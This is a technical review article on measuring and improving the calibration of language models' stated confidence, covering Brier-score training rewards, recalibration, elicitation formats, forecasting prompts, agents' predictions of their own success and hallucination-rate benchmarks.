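Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward pays nothing for admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

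The first term is necessary because, if the reward were only the negative Brier score, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a model whose answer has a probability p of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

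With a logarithmic penalty, a model could score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would expect a score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it would score zero if it gave a wrong answer on purpose and reported zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. The model's own accuracy determines V.

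| Training | Accuracy | Brier | ECE | AUC | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The model trained only on correctness was almost certain of every answer. An accuracy of 63% and a constant confidence of 100% give a V of 0.233 and a squared bias of 0.137, which add up to the observed Brier score of 0.37. The calibration reward lowered the score by 0.16, mostly by removing this bias. The remaining 0.02 or so came from better separating right answers from wrong ones, which also raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.69.

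Training on correctness alone lowered calibration error on these questions from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model had been overconfident from the start and was now right more often. But on six other datasets, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy barely changed. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.21 on those datasets, which is much lower but still large.

Asking the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its Brier score on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.35. The model trained for calibration scored 0.23 even without that analysis.

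*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, a method that trains reasoning and stated confidence separately because, when a single reward covers both, improving one can interfere with the other.

### Recalibration after training

Recalibration takes less compute than training to correct a bias, but a fixed rule applied to a model's probabilities can't add information. The best rule for the HotpotQA model that was certain of everything would replace 100% with 63% and lower its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23.

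The separate classifier did slightly better than that, at 0.22, because it is a second language model rather than a fixed rule. It reads the question and the answer, so it can find signs of error that the stated confidence doesn't contain. On mathematics problems it scored 0.15, compared with 0.17 for the calibration reward. The calibration reward did best, at 0.14, when the model was first trained on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, but that version lost accuracy on other subjects.

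Recalibration might have improved Turtel and colleagues' forecasts more than half as much as training did. The untrained model's calibration error was 0.110, so correcting the average forecast in each bin would have lowered its Brier score by at least 0.110², or 0.012. The Brier-trained model's score was 0.021 lower than the untrained model's. The recalibration estimate is again a best case, because the correction is fitted to the test questions.

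*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* provides the clearest comparison, reporting Murphy's terms before and after training on the Brier score. The model, Qwen3-30B, read experimental results and judged whether a biological hypothesis was true. The hypotheses covered the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and links between genes and human traits. Half of them were true, so V was 0.25.

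| Version | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | Recalibrated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, untrained | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Immediate answer, trained | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.23 |
| With reasoning, untrained | 0.297 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.14 |
| With reasoning, trained | 0.207 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.18 |

When the model answered immediately, about three quarters of the improvement came from better calibration. Perfect recalibration would have lowered the untrained model's Brier score to about 0.224, but training lowered it to 0.193 because it also more than doubled the recalibrated slope. When the model reasoned first, training did better than perfect recalibration by less than 0.01.

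The improvement in calibration carried over to new subjects better than the improvement in ranking hypotheses. When the researchers trained a version of the model on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, it stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. It had learned how confident to be in general, but the knowledge needed to separate true hypotheses from false ones was specific to each area.

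Recalibration also needs resolved questions, and a correction fitted to one model may be wrong for another. Fine-tuning raised average probabilities in the Llama models and lowered them in the Qwen models, so a shift that helped one family could harm the other. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for a direct comparison of training and recalibration using the same model, data and amount of compute.

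## Changes with the way a probability is elicited

Researchers can also change a model's probabilities without training it, by asking for them in a different way. A new format might only rescale the old probabilities, for example by moving them all towards 50%, which recalibration could also do. A better format draws out information that the old probabilities didn't contain.

AUC can distinguish these cases because rescaling doesn't change it. If a study doesn't report AUC, the slope divided by the square root of the scatter is a rough substitute, since stretching all the probabilities by the same factor doesn't change that ratio either. Calibration error alone is not enough, because it can fall in either case.

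### Written percentages

The simplest format is to ask the model to write a percentage. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right.

Rounding does little harm by itself. If a calibrated forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%, the Brier score rises by only about 0.0008, which is one twelfth of the square of the rounding interval. Giving most questions the same probability is much worse. It shrinks both the slope and the scatter, and it adds bias if the probability is too high. Gemini's Brier score would be about 0.03 lower if it had given a rating of 79 to the answers it rated 100.

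Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. For GPT-5.2 on the MMLU knowledge test, this scale cut the calibration error from 0.082 to 0.054. But when each bin held the same number of answers, the error fell only from 0.051 to 0.048, so most of the apparent improvement came from the choice of bins. The scale also improved meta-d′, a measure of discrimination. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, the gains equal a rise in AUC of about 0.02 or less.

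Even these small gains are uncertain, because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The answers Gemini rated 100 were barely more accurate than its other answers, which limits its AUC to about 0.65, but the paper reports 0.79.

Written percentages can also leave out information that a model has. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and their ratings separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity reached AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

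### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score in several ways:

- They can use the probability of the answer itself, usually averaged over its tokens.
- They can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token for "True". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this, and calls the result P(True).
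- They can average over the numbers the model might write. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looks at the first digit after "0." and treats an 8 as 0.85 and a 9 as 0.95. A model that gives 60% to 8 and 40% to 9 gets a confidence of 0.89.

Averaging over digits avoids rounding to a single frequently used number, but it keeps every probability between 5% and 95%. The other two methods often give values close to 0% or 100%, especially after preference training, which increases both the slope and the scatter.

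Early studies disagreed about which format was best. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that written confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that written confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, and that agreement among repeated answers worked better than written confidence.

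Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the comparison between written confidence and token probability depends heavily on how researchers measure token probability. Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, they kept each answer and its written confidence fixed and measured the answer's probability after different prompts.

| Confidence measure | ECE | AUC |
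|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token measures have almost the same calibration error but very different AUCs, and they are biased in opposite directions. The average token probability was 14.9% after the bare question and 73.2% after the original prompt. Calibration error can't be smaller than the size of the bias, so average accuracy must have been between about 42% and 46%. The bias was therefore about −29 points after the bare question and +29 after the original prompt.

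The change in AUC means that the original prompt did more than rescale the probabilities. Most of the improvement came from the instructions. Asking for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, raised the AUC to about 0.72. This is probably because models often answer a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer depends partly on its form.

Kim and Kang also supplied answers for models to rate. On average, the models gave correct answers 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong answers to the same questions. This difference directly measures slope, and it is very small. On the trivia dataset, rewording a correct answer into its standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points, so wording can add a lot of scatter.

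*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on school science questions. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave a lower Brier score than using the answer's average token probability (0.370 compared with 0.427), and a lower calibration error (0.339 compared with 0.383). These figures don't show whether asking the model was also a more reliable way to give correct answers higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and both Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

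### Agreement among repeated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence another way, as the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. With ten answers, this share can only be a multiple of 10%, and chance variation in it can increase the scatter by as much as 0.025.

For forecasts, the share of Yes answers can be far more extreme than the model's information justifies. If the evidence supports a 70% chance, a model might still answer Yes every time, giving a forecast of 100%. Such extreme forecasts increase both the slope and the scatter. Asking for a percentage on each run and averaging the results, as in the earlier section on scatter, avoids this problem.

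*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three formats on the same 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for written confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But written confidence was better for choosing which questions to answer. With only 50 questions, none of these differences is reliable.

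### Labels, ranges and multiple estimates

Researchers can also ask for a verbal label and convert it to a number. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) used a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("extremely likely"). Dividing by 10 turns the lowest label into 10%, while subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 turns it into 0%. The choice of conversion can change the bias, slope and scatter, but not the order of the forecasts.

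In *LEAP* (2026), the model labels the evidence instead of the forecast. It first estimates a base rate without seeing any evidence, then reads each item separately and labels how strongly the item supports each outcome. A fixed rule converts the labels into likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines them with the base rate.

Suppose the base rate is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each of two news reports is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. If the reports are independent, the combined odds are 9 to 4, or 69%. If both repeat the same announcement, the evidence should count only once, which gives odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. Counting the same evidence twice makes forecasts too extreme.

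Asking for a choice among ranges, such as 0–20% or 20–40%, works like coarse rounding. If researchers replace each range with its midpoint, a calibrated forecaster's Brier score worsens by about 0.003, and any differences between forecasts in the same range disappear. The closest test to this by Dai and Wang used a scale from 0 to 5, and every model had its worst discrimination on that scale.

*Hearsay or Fact?* tested a format designed to avoid extreme answers. Models gave five possible probabilities with a weight for each, and the researchers took the weighted average. Compared with asking for one number, this made answers at the ends of the scale less common in all 15 model setups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But it weakened the models' response to new evidence in some setups, by up to 13.7 points. Using only the estimate with the highest weight preserved more of that response in 14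 of the 15 setups, which suggests that averaging compressed the probabilities. The statements had no recorded outcomes, so the study can't show which format was more accurate.

### Forecasting prompts

Forecasting prompts often include advice on how to think about the question. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 such prompts with a plain request for a percentage. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same 100 ForecastBench questions.

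The study reports the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts for each prompt, and how each prompt changed the Brier score. With a base rate, these figures are enough to estimate the slope and scatter. The table assumes that 40% of the questions resolved Yes and uses a Brier score of about 0.220 for the plain prompt, estimated from the study's averages.

| Prompt | Brier | Slope | Scatter | Slope / √scatter |
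|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.220 | 0.12 | 0.031 | 0.68 |
| Start from a base rate | 0.204 | 0.17 | 0.036 | 0.87 |
| Reason step by step first | 0.204 | 0.18 | 0.041 | 0.88 |
| Avoid round numbers | 0.227 | 0.11 | 0.031 | 0.63 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 0.245 | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.55 |

Starting from a base rate raised the ratio in the last column, as did reasoning step by step, so both seem to have done more than rescale the forecasts. The Bayesian prompt nearly doubled the scatter with little effect on the slope, making the forecasts more extreme but not more informative. These conclusions hold for any base rate from 30% to 50%.

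The plain forecasts were only 13 points from 50% on average because the models had little information about the questions, not because they were hedging. A calibrated forecaster with the same slope would have a scatter of about 0.025, less than the 0.031 in the table, so spreading the forecasts further would have made them worse.

The evidence for the better prompts is weak. In the main analysis, no prompt did significantly better than the plain request, although a simpler test favoured the base-rate prompt. The Bayesian prompt was significantly worse in both. In a second experiment with two additional models, a prompt that combined base rates with step-by-step reasoning left the Brier score unchanged.

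Asking about both an event and its opposite can remove the tendency, measured in OptimismBench, to overstate the probability of whichever outcome the question names. Suppose a model would give the event a probability t but adds h to both answers, so it gives t + h for the event and 1 − t + h for the opposite. Averaging the first answer with 1 minus the second gives t. This also cancels some of the random error, but it doesn't change the slope. The benefit disappears if the answers about the opposite are much less accurate, as they were for GPT-5.1.

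*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether probabilities for related events are consistent, both across separate chats and within one chat. Consistency is easier within one chat, because the model has its first answer in context and can subtract it from 100%. It may therefore reflect arithmetic rather than better information about the event.

### Reasoning before the number

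Models write from left to right, so reasoning can affect a probability only if the model writes the reasoning first. In *CHAIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared immediate answers with answers after reasoning on eight forecasting datasets. They also applied temperature scaling to the immediate answers, which moves all forecasts towards or away from 50%. The table shows average Brier scores for two groups of four datasets.

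| Model | Datasets | Immediate | Immediate, rescaled | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | First four | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | First four | 0.254 | 0.237 | 0.228 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | First four | 0.244 | 0.233 | 0.220 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Other four | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.259 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Other four | 0.242 | 0.226 | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Other four | 0.244 | 0.228 | 0.251 |

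On the first four datasets, reasoning helped every model more than rescaling did, so it may have drawn out extra information or reduced a bias that temperature scaling can't correct. On the other four, which included clinical trials and golf, reasoning made two of the three models worse, and rescaling did better every time. Reasoning first therefore has no consistent effect, at least for these older models.

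### Structured reasoning in CHAIN

Liu and colleagues' system, CHAIN, replaces free-form reasoning with a fixed procedure. A language model extracts causal links from documents, such as "a drought causes higher food prices". The system finds chains of links that lead to the event, and gives more weight to recent evidence and to causes close to the event. It then combines the chains into a probability and averages this with the language model's own forecast, giving the causal estimate at most 60% of the weight.

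The system also tries to avoid double counting by dropping chains that share too many links. One supporting chain with a strength of 0.5 gives a probability of 75%, and two give 87.5%, which would be too high if both chains were the same evidence.

Liu and colleagues report Murphy's terms as well as calibration error. The table averages over eight datasets and three models.

| Forecasts | Brier | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
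|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| CHAIN | 0.202 | 0.014 | 0.047 |

About 60% of the improvement came from better calibration, and most of the rest came from higher resolution. V was about 0.235, so the immediate answers were worse than the base-rate forecast and CHAIN was about 14% better. The rise in resolution is equivalent to adding about 8 points to the slope after recalibration. (The accuracy figures imply only 128 questions per dataset, so chance inflates reliability and resolution in both rows. The differences between the rows should be more trustworthy.)

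Neither rescaling alone nor extra sampling achieved this. Temperature scaling, fitted without the labels of the test questions, lowered the Brier score of the immediate answers only to 0.237. Averaging five forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 lowered its score from 0.235 to 0.231, while CHAIN scored 0.199 with the same model and number of calls.

But CHAIN also had documents to read, while the immediate answers were given without any, so the extra resolution could have come from the documents rather than the structure. The comparison with other systems that retrieve documents is fairer, but its results are mixed. On the first four datasets, CHAIN with DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.179 and the best alternative scored 0.212. On the other four, when every system used the same set of relevant documents, CHAIN's lead was only 0.004 (0.226 against 0.230). Its calibration error was also lower, at 0.082 against 0.122,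 which could account for the whole lead.

The causal calculation may also matter less than the design suggests. With DeepSeek-V3, 49% of the forecasts had no usable causal chain, so the final probability came entirely from the language model. Randomly reassigning the strengths of the causal links changed the average Brier score by only 0.0002. The direction of the links did matter, since reversing all of them raised the average score by 0.020.

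One example shows why limiting the weight on the causal estimate is useful. The question was whether IBM would launch a product called "Sovereign Core" by the end of February 2026. CHAIN found 34 chains in favour and 5 against, and combined them into a probability of 99.999%. That is hard to justify, because the chains probably share some of their evidence. Averaging this estimate with the language model's forecast gave a final probability of 84%, and IBM did launch the product.

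## Models' probabilities about their own success

The 38 people who forecast college basketball games for Yates also rated their knowledge of the teams in each game as good, fair or poor. On average, they scored no better on the games they felt they knew more about. The average correlation between the rating and the Brier score on a game was −0.007. Only five people had a significant correlation, and four of them did better on games they felt they knew less about. People who rated their knowledge higher overall didn't score significantly better either.

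People tended to give probabilities closer to 50% when they felt they knew less. Yates scored good knowledge as 1 and poor knowledge as 3, and the average correlation between this rating and the probability's squared distance from 50% was −0.648.

Feeling knowledgeable led people to give more extreme probabilities but did not make them more accurate. If someone always says 80% and their average Brier score is no better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, the team they favour wins at most 65% of the time.

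Yates saw a practical problem in this, because a forecast near 50% can mean that the forecaster has strong evidence on both sides or knows almost nothing. The participants' ratings of their own knowledge would not have shown whose forecasts to trust, although asking for such ratings seems like a sensible way to tell the two cases apart. Yates noted that his participants were amateurs and that professionals might judge their own knowledge better.

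### How accuracy changes the score

When a language model judges its own answers, the base rate is its accuracy a, so V is a(1 − a). A model can change its own V by getting more or fewer answers right.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Both have a bias of zero and a slope of zero, so neither model's probabilities distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The first model would need a slope of 0.625 to reach 0.09 with calibrated probabilities.

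On hard tasks, a model's Brier score can get worse as the model becomes more accurate. A model that gives its overall accuracy as its probability of success on every task scores 0.09 when it is right 10% of the time and 0.25 when it is right half the time.

Bias depends on accuracy too. A model that assigns every answer a 95% probability of being correct has a bias of 35 percentage points at 60% accuracy and 5 points at 90% accuracy. Its Brier score falls from 0.3625 to 0.0925 even though its probabilities stay the same.

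Comparisons between models should therefore report bias and slope separately, along with accuracy. But even the slope can mislead, because a stronger model makes different mistakes. In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions:

| Questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy ones | Right, says 90% | Right, says 90% |
| 30 harder ones | Wrong, says 20% | Right, says 90% |
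| 10 with a hidden trap | Wrong, says 90% | Wrong, says 90% |
| **Bias** | +9 points | 0 |
| **Slope** | 0.525 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | 0.099 | 0.090 |

The stronger model has a slope of zero because it correctly answers the 30 questions that the weaker model got wrong and had given a lower probability of success. Its remaining mistakes are all on questions where neither model gives a lower probability.

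One solution is to compare the models only on questions where both were right or both were wrong. Here that leaves 70 questions, on which the two models have identical probabilities and a slope of zero. Another is to give every model the same list of right and wrong answers to judge. This also gives every model the same V, but it measures how well a model checks answers in general, and a model might be better or worse at checking its own.

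### Judging answers and predicting knowledge

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, tested two kinds of self-assessment. P(True), described in the previous section, is the probability that a proposed answer is right. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated without reference to any particular answer.

Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format, and P(True) also improved with size. P(True) improved further when a model saw many of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Models trained to predict P(IK) partly generalized to new kinds of tasks, but were poorly calibrated on them.

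Good calibration in larger models does not show that they have more slope, since a model that gives its overall accuracy as its probability on every question is perfectly calibrated but has zero slope. The poor calibration on new tasks may arise because a model carries over its confidence from the tasks it was trained on. If it learned its confidence from questions it gets right 80% of the time, it would start with a bias of 30 points on questions it gets right half the time.

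*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks a model whether it knows the answer to a question, Yes or No, instead of asking for a probability. It tells the model to reply Yes only if it is sure, then compares the reply with the answer the model gives when asked the question directly. If Yes counts as 100% and No as 0%, the slope is the share of Yes replies on questions the model gets right minus the share on questions it gets wrong.

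In one example, a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but responded that it did not know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. In another, it responded that it did not know when given the question alone, but gave a detailed wrong answer when the prompt included the added sentence. Mismatches in either direction reduce the slope. They also suggest that some apparent failures of self-knowledge are due to sensitivity to wording.

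### Predicting success before an attempt

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own success on coding tasks before attempting them. In the prompt, they warned the models that failing after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". They turned off reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

All the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested overestimated their success rate, but most ranked tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, as measured by AUC. In the Llama and GPT families, models with greater general ability were no better at estimating their success rate or ranking tasks. In the Claude family, bias fell and AUC rose as general ability increased, although most Claude models had a lower AUC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

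The fall in Claude's bias could reflect lower estimates, more solved tasks or both. The lack of a trend in the other families is also hard to interpret because, as in the example of the 100 questions, a more capable model may have fewer failures that are easy to foresee. The study measures discrimination by AUC, and the slope can't be calculated from AUC alone.

A second experiment largely removed the differences in accuracy. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one coding task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Each task was equally likely to come from the 271 that every model had solved or the 193 that every model had failed, so the base rate was 50% and V was 0.25 for every model. The researchers adjusted the set of tasks slightly for two models released later.

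This makes the models comparable, but it leaves out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others didn't. A model could do well on the remaining tasks just by recognising which ones are hard for any model. To test whether a model knows its own abilities, researchers would need to check whether its confidence predicts its own results better than it predicts another model's, and only the omitted tasks can show a difference.

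The profits have a direct connection to slope. Half the contracts are solvable, so

expected profit = ½ × share of solvable contracts accepted − ½ × share of unsolvable contracts accepted

If accepting counts as 100% and declining as 0%, the difference between the two shares is the slope of the decisions. Profit per contract is half that slope. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and one that always decides correctly earns $0.50 per contract.

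GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as it had at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profit rose even though its AUC did not improve and its stated confidence fell only a little.

Each model accepted a contract when its stated chance of success was above a fairly consistent threshold. All the models were risk-averse, so their thresholds were above the 50% that would maximise profit. Many of Sonnet's estimates were probably just above its threshold, so a slight drop in confidence was enough to make it refuse those contracts.

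No model fully corrected its bias. Even on the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above 50%.

### Updating during a long task

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix reported problems in real software. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after every call and once more after submitting its work.

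This design makes it easy to compare a model's probabilities across steps. The final outcomes are the same at every step, so V doesn't change, and any change in the Brier score must come from the model's probabilities.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked on the tasks, though the researchers had expected familiarity with the tasks to improve the estimates. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUC after submitting than after their first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies of simpler questions in which many models were also more overconfident after answering than before.

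The Sonnet models' AUC rose at first, then fell below its starting point. Their confidence increased quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. The table shows how this could affect the Yates components, using invented figures for an agent that solves 60% of its tasks.

| Stage | Mean estimate, solved tasks | Mean estimate, failed tasks | Slope | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
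| Start | 70% | 60% | 10 points | +6 points |
| Middle | 85% | 65% | 20 points | +17 points |
| End | 90% | 82% | 8 points | +27 points |

In this example, estimates made in the middle of the task best predict which attempts will succeed, although the average estimate is already less accurate than at the start. Asking for another estimate after submission can also help. Several Sonnet models had a significantly better AUC when the prompt told them they had finished and asked whether their edits had resolved the problem.

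The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so current agents may update their estimates differently.

### What a guessing rate reveals

Some tests don't ask for a probability and record only whether a model answers or declines. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs one such test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers 3,000 open-ended questions once, without tools.

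The test reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Any two of these figures determine the third, so we can work out how often each model was right, wrong or neither. The table gives the results for four models, based on the leaderboard and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column leaves out partly right answers.

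| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 96% |

Opus 5.5's hallucination rate of 50% means that when it did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. It doesn't mean that half of all its answers were wrong, since about four in five were right.

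These figures don't include probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate the bias, slope or scatter of a model's confidence. They also don't show whether the model would have answered a declined question correctly. But they limit the possible values for the slope of the decision to answer, which is the share answered among questions the model would get right minus the share answered among those it would get wrong.

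The slope is highest if the model would have got every declined question wrong. In that case, it answered every question it could get right and a share of the others equal to its hallucination rate. If we ignore partly right answers, the slope is 1 minus that rate, or 0.89 for Carbon.

For a lower limit, suppose that Carbon would have been right 68% of the time if it had answered everything, matching the highest accuracy on the leaderboard. Of every 100 questions, it would then have answered 58 of the 68 it could get right and 4.6 of the 32 it couldn't, so the slope would be 0.85 − 0.14 = 0.71. The same assumptions put the slope between 0.64 and 0.96 for Argon and between 0.42 and 0.50 for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1's slope is at most about 0.31.

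The Gemini models' decisions about whether to answer therefore separated questions they could answer correctly from those they couldn't much better than the Claude models' decisions did. That doesn't prove that the Gemini models' underlying confidence was better. Opus's confidence might have been equally informative, but Opus might have answered even when its confidence was low because its threshold for answering was lower.

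A model's hallucination rate can change a lot without much change in its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. If GPT-6 Astra had declined more questions at random, its accuracy should have fallen unless it had also learned many more answers, so the extra questions it declined were probably mostly ones it would have got wrong. But the older model might have been just as unsure about those questions and guessed.

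A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions at random, which takes no self-knowledge. Suppose it answers every question and gets 60% right, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If it instead declines a random half of the questions, it gets 30% right and 20% wrong, and the rate falls to 20/70, or 29%. A model that declines almost all questions will have a low rate even if it would get few of them right. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

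The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, its rate is 20%. If it learns the answers to 20 of the declined questions, its rate rises to 33%, although it still gives 10 wrong answers. This makes it harder to interpret the results for GPT-6.2 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's, and its hallucination rate was 59%, compared with 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

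The company's main index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With Fable 5.1's figures, replacing a few refusals with right answers would barely change the combined score, because the rise in the hallucination rate would roughly offset the gain in accuracy.

A score that uses stated confidence can show more than one that ignores it. Version 2 of Artificial Analysis's Decision Index (2026), which ranks models built for quick classification, gives right answers 50 to 100 points and wrong answers 0 to 50, depending on the model's confidence. The index also varies the wording of the "I don't know" option so that a model's result doesn't depend on one phrase.

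The formula determines whether such a score rewards honesty. Awarding points in proportion to confidence would reward exaggeration, as an absolute penalty does. A squared penalty would avoid this, and would be a rescaled version of the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training.

Even then, the score would combine a model's accuracy with how well it assesses its own answers. With a squared penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% as its confidence would get 90.5 points. A model that is right 60% of the time, and gives 100% when it is right and 0% when it is wrong, would get 80.

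### Deciding whether to answer, decline or ask for help

Suppose a right answer is worth r, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth nothing. Answering is worthwhile when the probability p of being right satisfies

p × r > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (r + c)

The threshold is 50% when a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, as in the coding contracts and the AA-Omniscience net score, and 80% when a mistake loses four times as much as a right answer gains.

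A known bias is easy to correct for. If a model's probabilities are all 10 points too high, the user can raise an 80% threshold to 90% and make the same decisions as with unbiased probabilities. Two invented models, which each solve half of the coding contracts, show how much this adjustment can achieve.

- Model A says 95% on 70% of the tasks it can solve and on 30% of the tasks it can't. It says 80% on the rest.
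- Model B says 87.5% every time.

Both models have a bias of 37.5 points, and their Brier scores are similar, at 0.366 for A and 0.391 for B. With a threshold of 50%, both accept every contract and earn nothing on average. With a threshold of 90%, Model A accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others, for an average profit of $0.20. No threshold helps Model B, because it accepts either every contract or none.

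A small slope does not always mean that confidence is useless. Model A's slope is only 6 points, but its scatter is also small, at 0.005, and replacing 95% with 70% and 80% with 30% would raise the slope to 16 points. A threshold uses the same separation without changing the stated probabilities.

Choosing the threshold requires a record of past successes and failures. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) noticed that people were using a default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task, and warned that this can greatly reduce performance. Their warning was about models that judge other systems' output, but it applies equally to self-assessments.

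A single threshold works less well when the bias varies. If a model is 5 points too confident about history and 40 points too confident about law, any threshold that suits one subject will be wrong for the other. The threshold may also need to change when the model moves to harder questions. A threshold also can't separate answers that have the same probability. In the study of rating scales described earlier, even the strictest threshold would accept every answer that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 100, about a fifth of which were wrong.

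When a user can accept few mistakes, a model with little slope has to decline most questions. The model that Damani and colleagues trained to report its confidence was right 62.1% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.21. If it was calibrated, its slope was about 11 points and its probabilities had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If they were also roughly normally distributed, only about one answer in 25 would pass a 90% threshold. Lowering the threshold would let more answers through, but more of them would be wrong than the user wanted to accept.

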